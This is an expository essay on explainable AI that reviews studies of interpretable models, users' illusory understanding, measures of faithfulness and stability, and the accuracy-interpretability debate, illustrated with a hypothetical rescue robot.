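*Following the model.* On typical apartments, participants would have done better on average to accept the model's price than to adjust it. Yet people with the visible two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs, although in the first experiment they reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

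*Catching errors.* The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models priced it far too high because they used the number of bathrooms without comparing it with the number of bedrooms. People who could see inside the model corrected this price less than people with a black box. The later experiments looked for the reason.

| Experiment | Participants | Change in the design | Did people with a visible model correct the price less? |
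|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before they met the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about the unusual layout | Yes without the warning; no significant difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations. One is overload, meaning that people studying the model's numbers may not notice that an apartment is unusual. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people could still see their guess of the model's prediction when they gave their own final estimate. Those who could simulate the model well had guessed high, and seeing that guess may have raised their own estimate.

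In the fourth experiment, people no longer made a guess about the model, but those who could see the model still corrected the price less. Anchoring on one's own guess therefore can't fully explain the result. The warning's effect is consistent with overload, though some difference may remain for the more unusual of the two apartments in that experiment, and the study was too small to confirm it.

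The participants were members of the public pricing apartments with one kind of model, and the researchers acknowledge that experts or other tasks could give different results. The researchers don't conclude that designers should hide their models. They found the bathroom error themselves by reading the model's numbers. They suggest hiding the details until a user asks for them, and having people make their own estimate first.

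For a rescue crew, the finding means that a tester should check whether teammates notice the robot's mistakes, as well as whether they can predict its actions. Suppose the robot mistakes a hanging curtain for a leaning wall. A teammate who knows the rules will correctly predict "skip" from the risk reading on her handheld. But she may not look up and notice the curtain, and she may be less likely to if she is busy checking the reading against the rules.

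### Feeling that one understands

Asking people whether they understand would be much easier. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) asked 128 participants to rate charts about a model's decisions in seven scenarios. When a language model added a written explanation, ratings of perceived understanding rose by an estimated 0.35 (95 percent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.43), and ratings of perceived trust rose by 0.26. The participants felt helped, but their ratings don't measure whether they could predict the model's decisions any better.

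*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) describes the illusion of explanatory depth, which leads people to believe that they understand a system in more detail than they do. (XAI is short for explainable artificial intelligence.) Some studies therefore test people's understanding as well as asking them to rate it. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), for example, participants rate their own comprehension and also use explanations to pick the most accurate of three models.

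Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. Their 200 participants saw wavy lines on a chart and predicted whether a simulated AI would put each one in Class A or Class B. The AI classified each line by whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heat map coloured that stretch, but for some groups the researchers shifted the colour sideways so that it covered only 85, 70 or 55 percent of the right place. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it.

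| Overlap with the right place | Mean share of correct predictions | Share who agreed that they understood how the AI works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 59% |
| 70% | 54% | 40% |
| 55% | 53% | 37% |

Guessing would have given 50 percent. In the two lower groups, nobody got more than 75 percent right, yet well over a third said they understood. People's ratings correlated weakly to moderately with their scores when the heat map was fully correct, and mostly did not correlate otherwise.

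Even with the accurate heat map, fewer than half of the readers (23 of 51) predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers. The map was small and correct, but it showed only where to look, and readers had to work out for themselves what to look for. When the researchers asked what pattern the AI used, six people in this group described only the coloured areas.

Good predictors could not always state the rule either. Of the 23 good predictors, 12 named it correctly, 9 named something else and 2 reported no pattern. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that a wavy line is hard to put into words, so some of the other 11 may have known more than they could write down. But a tester who asked for the rule would still disagree with one who asked for predictions about who had understood.

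People can also understand everything in an interpretation and still read too much into it. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants generally read the stated information correctly, but when the researchers asked for something an explanation did not contain, they often made up a plausible answer without noticing. Some took the shape of a curve showing how one applicant's score would change with a single feature as evidence of how important that feature was.

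A teammate who is told, correctly, that heat and sound made no difference in room 12 might make the same mistake and conclude that the robot always ignores heat. That is false for every room below 60 percent.

Clearer wording may lead people to draw more unsupported conclusions. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found that people were more likely to draw such conclusions from the types of explanation they understood best. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for a different result, were harder to understand and misled fewer people. In interviews by Xuan and colleagues, access to further explanations did not reliably correct a false conclusion. They then built a chat system that tells the reader why her conclusion doesn't follow and gives her an explanation that answers her question. In an online study with 316 participants, the system significantly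 improved people's ability to recognise what an explanation could not tell them.

Self-ratings still have some use. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, people's ratings of difficulty largely matched their response times, although faster workers also earned more per hour, which may have influenced their ratings. People seem to be better at judging whether something was hard to read than whether they understood it correctly. Whether a crew likes a display also matters, because they may not use one they dislike.

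### Explicit for whom, and for what?

Some claims about explicitness can be made without naming a particular reader. In the alien experiments, complexity had effects in the same direction for meals and medicines, and the effects were similar across the different kinds of question. A designer can reasonably expect a new concept to slow most readers more than an extra line would. But over 90 percent of the readers in those experiments lived in the United States or Canada, and all had passed a practice test, so even this claim is about a particular population.

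Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, take a middle position that fits explicitness well. They argue that the quality of an explanation depends on who receives it, but that similar people will respond in similar ways, so a tester can assess it objectively within a suitable group. For the robot, that group might be firefighters with one day of training on the handheld. Once the manufacturer has specified this group, whether the four rules are explicit to its members is a question of fact.

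Rosenfeld and Richardson's definition includes the user but not the task, and the apartment experiments show why it needs both. People predicted the model's answers best when they could see a two-feature model, but they were worse at noticing a bad answer than people given a black box. A single score for "understandable to the intended user" can't reflect both results.

A full claim about explicitness would therefore name a group of readers, a task and a time limit. For example, the manufacturer could claim that nine out of ten trained firefighters can use the four rules to predict what the screen will show within ten seconds. A test of this claim should include questions that the rules can't answer, such as how many survivors are in the room, for which "the display doesn't tell me" is the correct answer.

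## What makes an interpretation faithful?

Rosenfeld and Richardson's definition of faithfulness depends on the word "logic", which they leave undefined. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found the same gap in their survey of research on language processing. Researchers wanted interpretations to reflect the model's true reasoning process, but they had no standard definition of such a process or standard way to compare two of them. Instead, they tested for properties they expected good interpretations to have, often with a test unique to one paper.

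An engineer can compare answers, remove features, or compare the steps inside the model, and each choice amounts to a different definition of faithfulness.

### Comparing answers

A decision tree or a rule list can make decisions itself, so an engineer can run it beside the model. For a surrogate g, a model f and n test inputs:

agreement = (number of inputs x for which g(x) = f(x)) ÷ n

The surrogate tree on the rescue robot's handheld matches 96 percent of the predictions made by the robot's model. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this measure to the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.

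LIME, the outcome tool that fits a simple model around a single decision, uses a local version. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the average distance between the simple model's outputs and the network's over a set of nearby inputs, so 0 is the best score. The score depends heavily on which inputs count as nearby. For Room 12, which has a collapse risk of 70 percent, an engineer might choose rooms with risks between 65 and 75 percent, all of which the network skips. A surrogate that always answered "skip" would then get a perfect score, and so would one with the rule "skip any room where the warmest spot is less than 100 degrees above the rest", even though neither mentions collapse risk.

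### Removing features

A list of feature scores makes no decisions, so an engineer can't compare its answers with the model's. But if the list gives collapse risk a high score and heat a low one, the model's answer should depend on the first reading much more than on the second. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested this by removing features one at a time. If sᵢ is the score of feature i, and p is the probability that the model assigns to its original answer, then:

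dropᵢ = p(x) − p(x with feature i removed)

faithfulness = correlation between the scores s₁, …, sₖ and the drops drop₁, …, dropₖ

Suppose the network gives "skip" a probability of 0.95 in room 12, and the engineer removes a reading by replacing it with the average from earlier rooms. Without the collapse reading, the probability falls to 0.10. Without heat or sound, it stays at 0.95. Three possible displays would score as follows:

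| Feature | Drop | Display 1 | Display 2 | Display 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Sound | 0 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Collapse risk | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Correlation with the drops | | 1.0 | −0.8 | 1.0 |

Display 3 gets a perfect score even though it makes heat and sound look almost as important as collapse risk, because correlation ignores the size of the gap between scores.

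The test also assumes that each feature contributes independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption. The decision-tree robot violates it in Room A, which is warm (7 degrees), noisy (5) and stable (15 percent). The tree returns "search" if either heat or sound is high enough. Both are in this room, so removing either one doesn't change the answer. Removing the collapse reading doesn't change it either, as long as the average collapse reading is below 60 percent. All three drops are 0, so the correlation is undefined even though the tree uses its readings.

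### Comparing internal steps

Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to define when a readable algorithm counts as a faithful interpretation of a network. They treat both as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule that determines each variable's value from the others. The network's variables are its neurons, while the algorithm's are concepts such as "unstable" and "warm".

Two maps connect them. The map τ translates the state of the network into values for the algorithm's variables. The map ω translates an intervention on the network, which forces some neurons to take chosen values, into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact abstraction if this holds for every intervention i in the chosen set:

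τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i)

The engineer gets the same result whether she intervenes on the network and then translates the outcome, or translates the intervention and then carries it out on the algorithm.

The usual intervention is an interchange. Suppose the engineer thinks that certain neurons represent the answer to the surrogate tree's first question, whether the room is unstable. She runs the network on Room A, which is stable, and records those neurons. Then she runs it on room 12 and overwrites the same neurons with the recorded values. In the tree, she changes the answer to the first question from "yes" to "no". The tree then checks the heat, which is 6 degrees, and returns "search". If the network also returns "search", she counts a success. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods for studying the internals of language models, uses the share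 of successes, called interchange intervention accuracy, as a graded measure of faithfulness.

### The first warm, silent room

A new robot shows how far these definitions can come apart. Its learned model f uses only heat, and its surrogate g uses only sound:

f(x) = "search" if heat is 5 degrees or more, otherwise "skip"

g(x) = "search" if the sound score is 4 or more, otherwise "skip"

In the data, exactly the same rooms reached the heat limit and the sound limit. So f and g return "search" for the same rooms, and their agreement is 100 percent. Adding more rooms of the same kind would not change the result.

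Then the robot reaches a room with 7 degrees of heat and a sound score of 0, where somebody lies unconscious. The network returns "search" and the surrogate returns "skip". A teammate who has read on her handheld that the robot decides based on sound will probably think it has malfunctioned, and she may overrule it.

Running the removal test would have shown her the problem beforehand. In an earlier room with 7 degrees and a sound score of 5, removing heat changes the network's answer, but removing sound does not. The surrogate implies the opposite, so the correlation is −1.

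Interchange tests might have missed the problem. Suppose the network has a neuron that switches on in warm rooms, and the engineer pairs it with the surrogate's test for sound. The neuron and the sound test have the same value in all the earlier rooms, so the outputs match whichever rooms she uses, and the accuracy is 100 percent. The mismatch appears when she sets the sound reading to 0 and leaves heat at 7. Causal abstraction rules out this surrogate only if the interventions include combinations of heat and sound that are absent from the data.

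Conversely, two models can agree on every possible room but take different steps. Suppose a surrogate first works out whether there is any sign of life (warm or loud), then whether the room is stable, and returns "search" if both are true. The network has one neuron for "warm and stable" and another for "loud and stable", and returns "search" if either is on. The answers always match, and removing a feature affects both models in the same way. But in an unstable room both neurons are off, whether or not the room is warm. If the engineer copies their values from a warm, unstable room into a cold, silent, stable one, the network returns "skip". If the engineer copies the surrogate's "sign of life" value between the same two rooms, the surrogate returns "search".

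Geiger and colleagues reject the assumption that identical predictions mean identical reasoning. Under that assumption, the surrogate and the network would reason the same way. They object that LIME gives the same explanation for models that behave identically but have different internal structures, so it reveals nothing about the steps between input and output. The teammate can accept this limitation, because the surrogate predicts every answer correctly. But an engineer who wanted to repair the network would waste her time looking for a "sign of life" neuron.

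### A network that contains its own explanation

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola designed their self-explaining network to avoid the gap between model and interpretation. They began with linear regression, the kind of model in the apartment experiments. People can read such a model because the features are measurements, each has a fixed coefficient that gives its effect, and the effects simply add up. They then loosened it in two steps:

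1. They let the coefficients depend on the input, with a neural network to compute them. The model becomes f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx, where θ(x) is the list of coefficients for input x.
2. They replaced the raw features with a small number of concepts, h(x), such as types of pen stroke, which another network can learn.

The result is:

f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

The explanation of a decision is the list of concepts with their coefficients.

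This form guarantees very little by itself. Suppose a robot's answer depends only on collapse risk. Its network could compute a total from the risk, divide it by the heat reading, use the result as heat's coefficient, and set the other two coefficients to 0. Multiplying heat by its coefficient would then give the correct total, but the explanation would credit heat with the whole answer.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore added a penalty during training:

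penalty = ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₓʰ(x)‖

The gradient ∇ₓf(x) measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input. Jₓʰ(x) measures how strongly each concept responds, so the second term is how the output would respond if the coefficients stayed fixed. If a model's only feature is heat and θ(x) = x, then f(x) = x². At 6 degrees, the explanation gives heat a coefficient of 6, but the output is rising by 12 per degree, so the penalty is 6. If the coefficient is 6 everywhere, the output rises by 6 per degree and the penalty is 0. The robot with the false heat coefficient would incur a penalty because its output responds to collapse risk, whose coefficient is 0.

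Training minimises the classification error plus λ times the penalty, with a further term when the network has to learn its concepts. A larger λ gives more weight to steady coefficients relative to accuracy. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.11 percent without the penalty to 98.7 percent at its strongest setting. On COMPAS, which contains defendants' records and a company's scores for their risk of reoffending, the network reached 82.02 percent accuracy and logistic regression 78.54 percent. This comparison with a simple model doesn't show how accurate an unrestricted network would have been.

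To measure faithfulness, they removed a concept by setting its coefficient to zero. They considered this more reliable than blacking out pixels, because removing a term from a sum has a clear meaning. But the test is close to circular, since deleting a term lowers the sum by exactly that term, however the network arrived at the coefficient. The robot that falsely credits heat would score well, because its answer drops sharply when heat's coefficient is set to zero, even though the heat reading never influenced the answer.

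### Stability

To measure stability, their third property, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched near an input x for the input x′ that changes the explanation most, relative to the change in the concepts:

L̂(x) = the largest value, over all x′ near x, of ‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ ÷ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

A low ratio means the explanation is stable. If the heat reading rises from 6.0 to 6.1 degrees and heat's coefficient moves from 0.20 to 0.21, the ratio is 0.1. If the coefficient jumps to 0.50 instead, the ratio is 3.

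When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added faint noise to an image of a digit, the predicted probability changed by no more than 0.0001, but the explanations from post-hoc methods changed considerably. Across several datasets, their own network gave substantially more stable explanations. Because methods such as LIME are slow to run, they searched less thoroughly for the worst case with those methods, which can only make the methods look more stable than they are.

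An explanation can also be too stable. Suppose a cold, silent room has a collapse risk of 59 percent. The network from room 12 skips it because heat and sound are low. At 61 percent, the network skips the room because of collapse risk, and heat and sound no longer affect the decision. The readings are almost the same and the network skips the room both times, but its reason has changed, so a faithful explanation must change abruptly too. Jacovi and Goldberg list another assumption behind common tests, that a model reasons similarly whenever its inputs and decisions are similar. This assumption fails for any model with a sharp threshold.

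### Later tests of self-explaining models

The stability measure divides by the change in the concepts, so it places no limit on how much the concepts themselves may change. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) exploited this in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*. They altered an image of a 9 so that its concept values came close to those of a 2, though it still looked like a 9 and the network still classified it as one. The coefficients barely changed. Across the test set, the concept values of an altered image were often closer to those of an image of a different digit than the concept values of ordinary images of the same digit are to one another.

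They also attacked a network that explains its answers by resemblance to typical examples. Its coefficients never change, so the formula gives it an instability of exactly 0 for every input. They still produced an image that the network correctly labelled 2 but whose nearest typical example was a 0.

These explanations were still accurate about the last step of the calculation, because the network did use those concept values, but a reader would draw the wrong conclusion from them.

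Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, found a more direct failure in graph neural networks, which classify networks of connected points such as molecules. Self-explaining versions mark the part of the graph that supposedly decided the answer. If that part really is sufficient, the model should give much the same probabilities when it receives nothing else. With G for the whole graph and E for the marked part, one of their measures is:

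unfaithfulness = 1 − exp(−KL(p(Y | G) ‖ p(Y | E)))

KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and 0 is the best score. Random parts of equal size were scored the same way.

| Model and data | Accuracy | Unfaithfulness, marked part | Unfaithfulness, random part |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGNN+P, molecules that may enter the brain | 86% | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| PIGNN+P, artificial graphs with one of two shapes | 100% | 0.50 | 0.42 |
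| ProtGNN, molecules that may cause mutations | 82% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the artificial graphs, a house shape or a five-point ring completely determines the label. The model labelled every graph correctly, but a random part of the graph scored better than the part the model marked. The perfect score in the last row is not evidence of faithfulness, because random parts scored just as well. Christiansen and colleagues suspect that such explanations are faithful to the concepts inside the model but lose accuracy when the software translates those concepts back into points and connections. Their study, which they describe as preliminary, covers only a few architectures. It supports Jacovi and Goldberg's earlier warning that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that researchers should test as strictly as post-hoc methods.

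### Convincing and faithful

The explanation "No sign of a person in the room" would satisfy most teammates, but it doesn't accurately describe the network's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg use *plausibility* to mean how convincing an interpretation is to people, and *faithfulness* to mean how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They illustrate the danger of a convincing but unfaithful explanation with a judge who reads one alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. A program trained to imitate human explanations will tend to produce plausible but unfaithful ones, since its training rewards resemblance to what a person would have written. A language model's account of its own reasoning raises the same worry.

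A faithful explanation can also look wrong. Suppose the robot has a camera and the handheld shows "skip: the door is red". The teammate would assume the display was broken, but if the network had picked up a pattern in door colours, this line would be the most valuable one on the screen. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that when an explanation looks odd, a person can't tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault.

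Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human ratings from any test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an interpretation wouldn't need one. They also exclude comparisons with explanations that people have marked as correct, because the model may have reached its answer in some other way, and an interpretation should account for wrong answers as well as right ones.

Better performance by users does not show that an interpretation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. A rescue crew might reasonably want such a system, as long as nobody told them that it showed the robot's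 reasons.

### Degrees of faithfulness

By 2020, researchers often treated faithfulness as a yes-or-no property and used counterexamples to show that an interpretation lacked it. Jacovi and Goldberg considered this unproductive because an interpretation approximates the model, so it loses information and will differ from the model on some input. They expected every method to fail a strict test and called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". That is too strong for the decision-tree robot, whose display leaves nothing out, but it is fair for any interpretation simpler than the model it explains.

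They proposed asking instead whether an interpretation is faithful enough to be useful, either for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs. The rescue robot illustrates the second option. Suppose 40 of every 100 rooms have a collapse risk above 60 percent. The network and the surrogate tree both skip all of these, so their 4 disagreements must be among the other 60 rooms, where they agree 93 percent of the time. The crew can rely on the display in unstable rooms and treat it with more caution elsewhere.

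Geiger and colleagues similarly turn causal abstraction into a graded measure. Its users must choose how to compare two states, how often each intervention occurs, and how to combine the results into one number. Geiger and colleagues note that, for safety, an interpretation may need to be perfectly faithful for some inputs but not for others. For a rescue crew, the choice of how to combine the results matters most. Getting 4 rooms in 100 wrong has little effect on an average, but some researchers use the largest error instead, which is the same whether one room or a hundred are wrongly marked "skip".

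### Tests on unnatural inputs

Removing a feature usually means making up an input, because the network needs three readings and the engineer has to replace the missing one. When she sets heat to 0 for a warm, noisy room, the input becomes that of a cold, noisy room, which the robot with the matching sensors never encountered in training. The training data didn't determine how a network should respond to that input, so a large drop may reflect an arbitrary response to it rather than how the network handles real rooms.

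*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) adds that tests using artificially changed inputs favour explanation methods that also use them. LIME and SHAP, another widely used method, create artificial inputs around a real one and fit a simple model to the original model's outputs for them. Such a test will give these methods higher scores for sharing its assumptions.

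The alternative, AXE, uses only real records. It takes the features that an explanation ranks highest, finds the records most similar on those features alone, and checks whether the model's answers for those records predict its answer for the record being explained. One example has four clusters of points and a model that uses only the first of two features. Points that are similar on the first feature all get the same answer, so an explanation that names that feature scores about 1, while one that names the second scores about 0.5, no better than guessing.

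AXE was then tested on models that based their decisions on a protected attribute, such as race or gender, but that other researchers had designed to make LIME or SHAP attribute those decisions to an innocuous feature. In all ten comparisons, AXE scored the true explanation above the false ones. One test that changes important features failed to do so in three of the ten, and one that changes unimportant features failed in seven.

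However, AXE would not help with the warm, silent room. Heat and sound always agreed in the data, so a room's sound score predicts the network's answer as well as its heat reading does. AXE would therefore rate "the robot uses sound" as highly as "the robot uses heat". Rawal and colleagues accept this kind of result in principle, because they hold that a model's behaviour on inputs unlike the data shouldn't affect the score. That is reasonable if the next building resembles the last one. To find out which sensor the network uses, the engineer has to test it in a room where heat and sound disagree, and the data contained no such room.

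Interchange interventions are a partial compromise. The engineer copies only values from real runs of the network, but she may still combine them in ways that no real room would produce.

### Measures in 2025 and 2026

There is no standard measure of faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications on testing explanations without human subjects and sorted their measures into 41 groups, only some of which concern faithfulness. They report that there is no agreed procedure for choosing among the measures. The basic difficulty, according to *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), is that the true reasoning of a complex model is usually unknown, so there is nothing to check an interpretation against.

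Causal abstraction does not necessarily avoid this, even though an engineer can observe and change every neuron, because the result depends on the map between neurons and readable variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak conditions, some map will match any network perfectly to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. In experiments, complex maps achieved over 80 percent interchange intervention accuracy on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, so the accuracy came from the maps. Allowing only linear maps removes the problem, but then the engineer will miss anything that a network stores in a more complicated form. Geiger and colleagues had already worried that this restriction might be too narrow.

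Researchers often report a single fidelity score with no margin of error, a problem that *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses. Asiaee defines fidelity as 1 minus the average disagreement between model and interpretation, over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. A score from a mild test, which swaps each internal variable with a probability of 0.1, is little evidence of how the interpretation would score on a severe test, which swaps each with a probability of 0.5. In experiments on digit classifiers and a small language model, some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support.

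Asiaee's simplest margin, for n tests and 95 percent confidence, is √(ln 40 ÷ 2n). If the engineer compared the network and the surrogate tree in 100 rooms and found 96 matches, the margin is almost 14 percentage points, so the true match rate could be as low as 82 percent. An exact calculation for yes-or-no results narrows the range to roughly 90 to 99 percent. To reduce the simple margin to 5 points, she would need to test 738 rooms and fix that number in advance. If she checks the score as she goes and stops when it looks good, the guarantee no longer holds, and she needs one of Asiaee's wider margins for repeated checking.

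These margins apply only to rooms like the ones she tested. If heat and sound agreed in all 738 rooms, the sound-only surrogate would match the network every time. She could then certify it as at least 95 percent faithful the day before the robot reached the warm, silent room, where heat and sound disagree.

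## When is a model or an agent transparent?

People call a model transparent when they can follow how it works. Rosenfeld and Richardson require an interpretation that is both explicit and faithful, written I ≃ L. Researchers who study human-machine teams usually call an agent transparent when it keeps people informed about what it is doing. A rescue robot can meet either standard without meeting the other.

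### The full list of weights and the enormous tree

The easiest way to get a perfectly faithful interpretation is to print the model. Suppose the robot's network has three inputs, two layers of 64 neurons and one output. A printout of its weights is identical to the model because it leaves nothing out. But the teammate would have to do 4,352 multiplications to work out the answer for one room by hand, which would take about six hours at five seconds each.

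A decision tree can be equally faithful and still be too big to understand as a whole. A tree with 4,096 leaves (the end points that hold the answers) and paths of equal length contains 4,095 questions. Only 12 of them apply to any one room, so the teammate can trace a single decision in under a minute. She still can't tell what kinds of rooms the robot tends to skip, because that also depends on the other 4,083 questions.

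Suppose a neural network has one neuron, which adds the heat reading to the sound score, subtracts a tenth of the collapse risk, and returns "search" if the total is above 3. For room 12 the total is 6 + 4 − 7 = 3, so the network returns "skip". For room 15 the total is 4 + 3 − 3 = 4, so it returns "search".

| What the teammate reads | Identical to the model? | Work for one room | Can she take in the whole? |
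|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight of the large network | Yes | About six hours | No |
| The tree with 4,096 leaves | Yes | 12 questions | No |
| The formula of the one-neuron network | Yes | One sum | Yes |
| A three-question surrogate for the large network | No | Up to three questions | Yes |

Only the one-neuron network is transparent to her, so the condition I ≃ L can't be used to classify whole families of algorithms as transparent or opaque. The families also overlap, since a statistician would call the one-neuron network a linear model.

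Rosenfeld and Richardson took part of their definition from Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues' 2018 survey of methods for explaining black boxes. As they report it, a decision model is transparent if people can directly understand the decision-making process without any additional information. I ≃ L left open whether a network with a perfect surrogate is transparent. Under this definition the network is still opaque, because the surrogate is additional information. But the definition doesn't specify who has to understand the process, and every reader needs some outside information, if only about what the heat reading measures.

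### Lipton's three levels

Lipton looks for transparency in three places:

- *Simulatability* concerns the whole model. A person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time.
- *Decomposability* concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation should have an intuitive explanation.
- *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning algorithm. For a linear model, for example, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a single solution.

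Lipton suggests that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on a model's total size and the other on the work needed for one answer, because a tree's size can grow much faster than that work. A person can easily simulate the tree with 4,096 leaves for one room, but not the whole tree. Lipton admits that "reasonable" time is subjective, but he thinks human limits keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. He concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, since a large one may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

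The huge tree does better on decomposability. Each of its 4,095 questions, such as whether heat is at least 5 degrees, makes sense on its own. Lipton warns against accepting decomposability too quickly, because a part can look meaningful and still mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy or weak immunity. If frail people get vaccinated more often and the model has no feature for frailty, vaccination can appear to raise the risk. A reader who concluded from this that vaccination does raise the risk would be wrong, even though the model really uses that weight.

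Algorithmic transparency is about the learning algorithm A, so it matters less to the teammate than to a manufacturer that wants the robot to retrain itself after every rescue without an engineer watching. Lipton says that deep learning lacks this transparency because its training methods work well, but nobody can guarantee in advance that they will work on a new problem.

Later work has changed this third level. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) defines algorithmic transparency as the ability to understand the procedure a model follows to generate its output, and gives the nearest-neighbour method as an example. That procedure belongs to the learned model f, so an engineer who follows Lipton and one who follows the later paper could test different things under the same name.

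Under Lipton's definitions, a simulatable model need not be decomposable or algorithmically transparent, although *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the levels as nested. Suppose the manufacturer removes the feature names and prints the three-question tree as "x₃ > 60", "x₁ ≥ 5" and "x₂ ≥ 4". Anyone can step through it in seconds, but its inputs no longer mean anything to the reader, so it isn't decomposable. It may not be algorithmically transparent either, since it might have come from a random search that could produce a different tree next time.

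### Does a transparent model have to be less accurate?

Rosenfeld and Richardson recommend that human-robot rescue systems be transparent and not merely interpretable. They accept that transparency may reduce performance somewhat, which in a rescue could mean that a robot skips a room with a survivor in it. In their chart of accuracy against explicitness, the more explicit types of algorithm are less accurate, though they caution that the chart may be over-simplified and could change as algorithms develop.

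Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She criticises a chart of this trade-off from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, because it is not based on data and its axes have no units. She also asks whether it would be fair to compare a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a 2018 deep network and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate.

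Rudin limits her claim to structured data with naturally meaningful features, such as a table of ages and past convictions. She writes that complex models often do no better on such data than logistic regression or a short list of rules. For example, US courts use risk scores from COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors, but according to Rudin, three rules about age and past crimes are equally accurate.

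She also argues that readable models can end up more accurate. When she worked to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, finding errors and false assumptions in the data, and processing the data again. Similarly, an engineer who reads the rescue robot's rule "above 60 percent collapse risk, skip" could ask why no unstable room ever held a survivor, and discover that crews never entered rooms like Room C.

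*Tables.* Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena*, a public benchmark of 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. It ranks methods by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point gap means the stronger method should win about 10 times for every loss. In *TabAbax*, a paper about their own model, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) give a recent ranking of 99 entries. The last column below estimates what share of a method's error would disappear, on average, if the best method for each dataset replaced it.

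| Method | What a person can read | Elo | Removable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a large pretrained network | Very little | 1,957 | 4% |
| LightGBM, many small trees that correct one another | Very little | 1,411 | 17% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | One curve per feature, and some pairs | 1,254 | 21% |
| Random forest, an average of many trees, untuned | Very little | 1,000 | 28% |
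| Nearest neighbours | The similar cases | 993 | 29% |
| Linear model | One weight per feature | 988 | 34% |

An Explainable Boosting Machine learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results, so a reader can inspect the effect of one feature, such as heat, on its own. It clearly outperforms the random forest, which hardly anybody could read, so a model that is hard to read isn't necessarily more accurate. Judging by its rating, it would beat LightGBM on about 29 datasets in 100, but the difference in removable error is small. Linear models are much further behind, which is evidence against Rudin's claim that the simplest methods usually perform about as well. The large pretrained networks, which did not exist when she wrote, have widened the gap.

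Rudin could fairly reply that a benchmark keeps its datasets fixed, so nobody can read the model, repair the records and try again. The ranking is also little help in judging how readable each entry is. Erickson and colleagues average eight copies of most models by default. Averaging eight linear price formulas still gives a linear formula, but eight averaged decision trees are no longer one tree, and the ranking has no entry for a single decision tree.

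The size of the loss depends on how the features combine. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) observes that additive models, such as the Explainable Boosting Machine, perform worse when the answer depends on many features acting together, but remain competitive on tables, particularly small ones. Suppose a warm spot suggests a survivor in a building without power, but a radiator in a building with power. A single curve for heat can't go up for one building and down for the other. The model stays fairly readable if the engineer adds a joint term for heat and power, but not if it needs interactions among five or six features.

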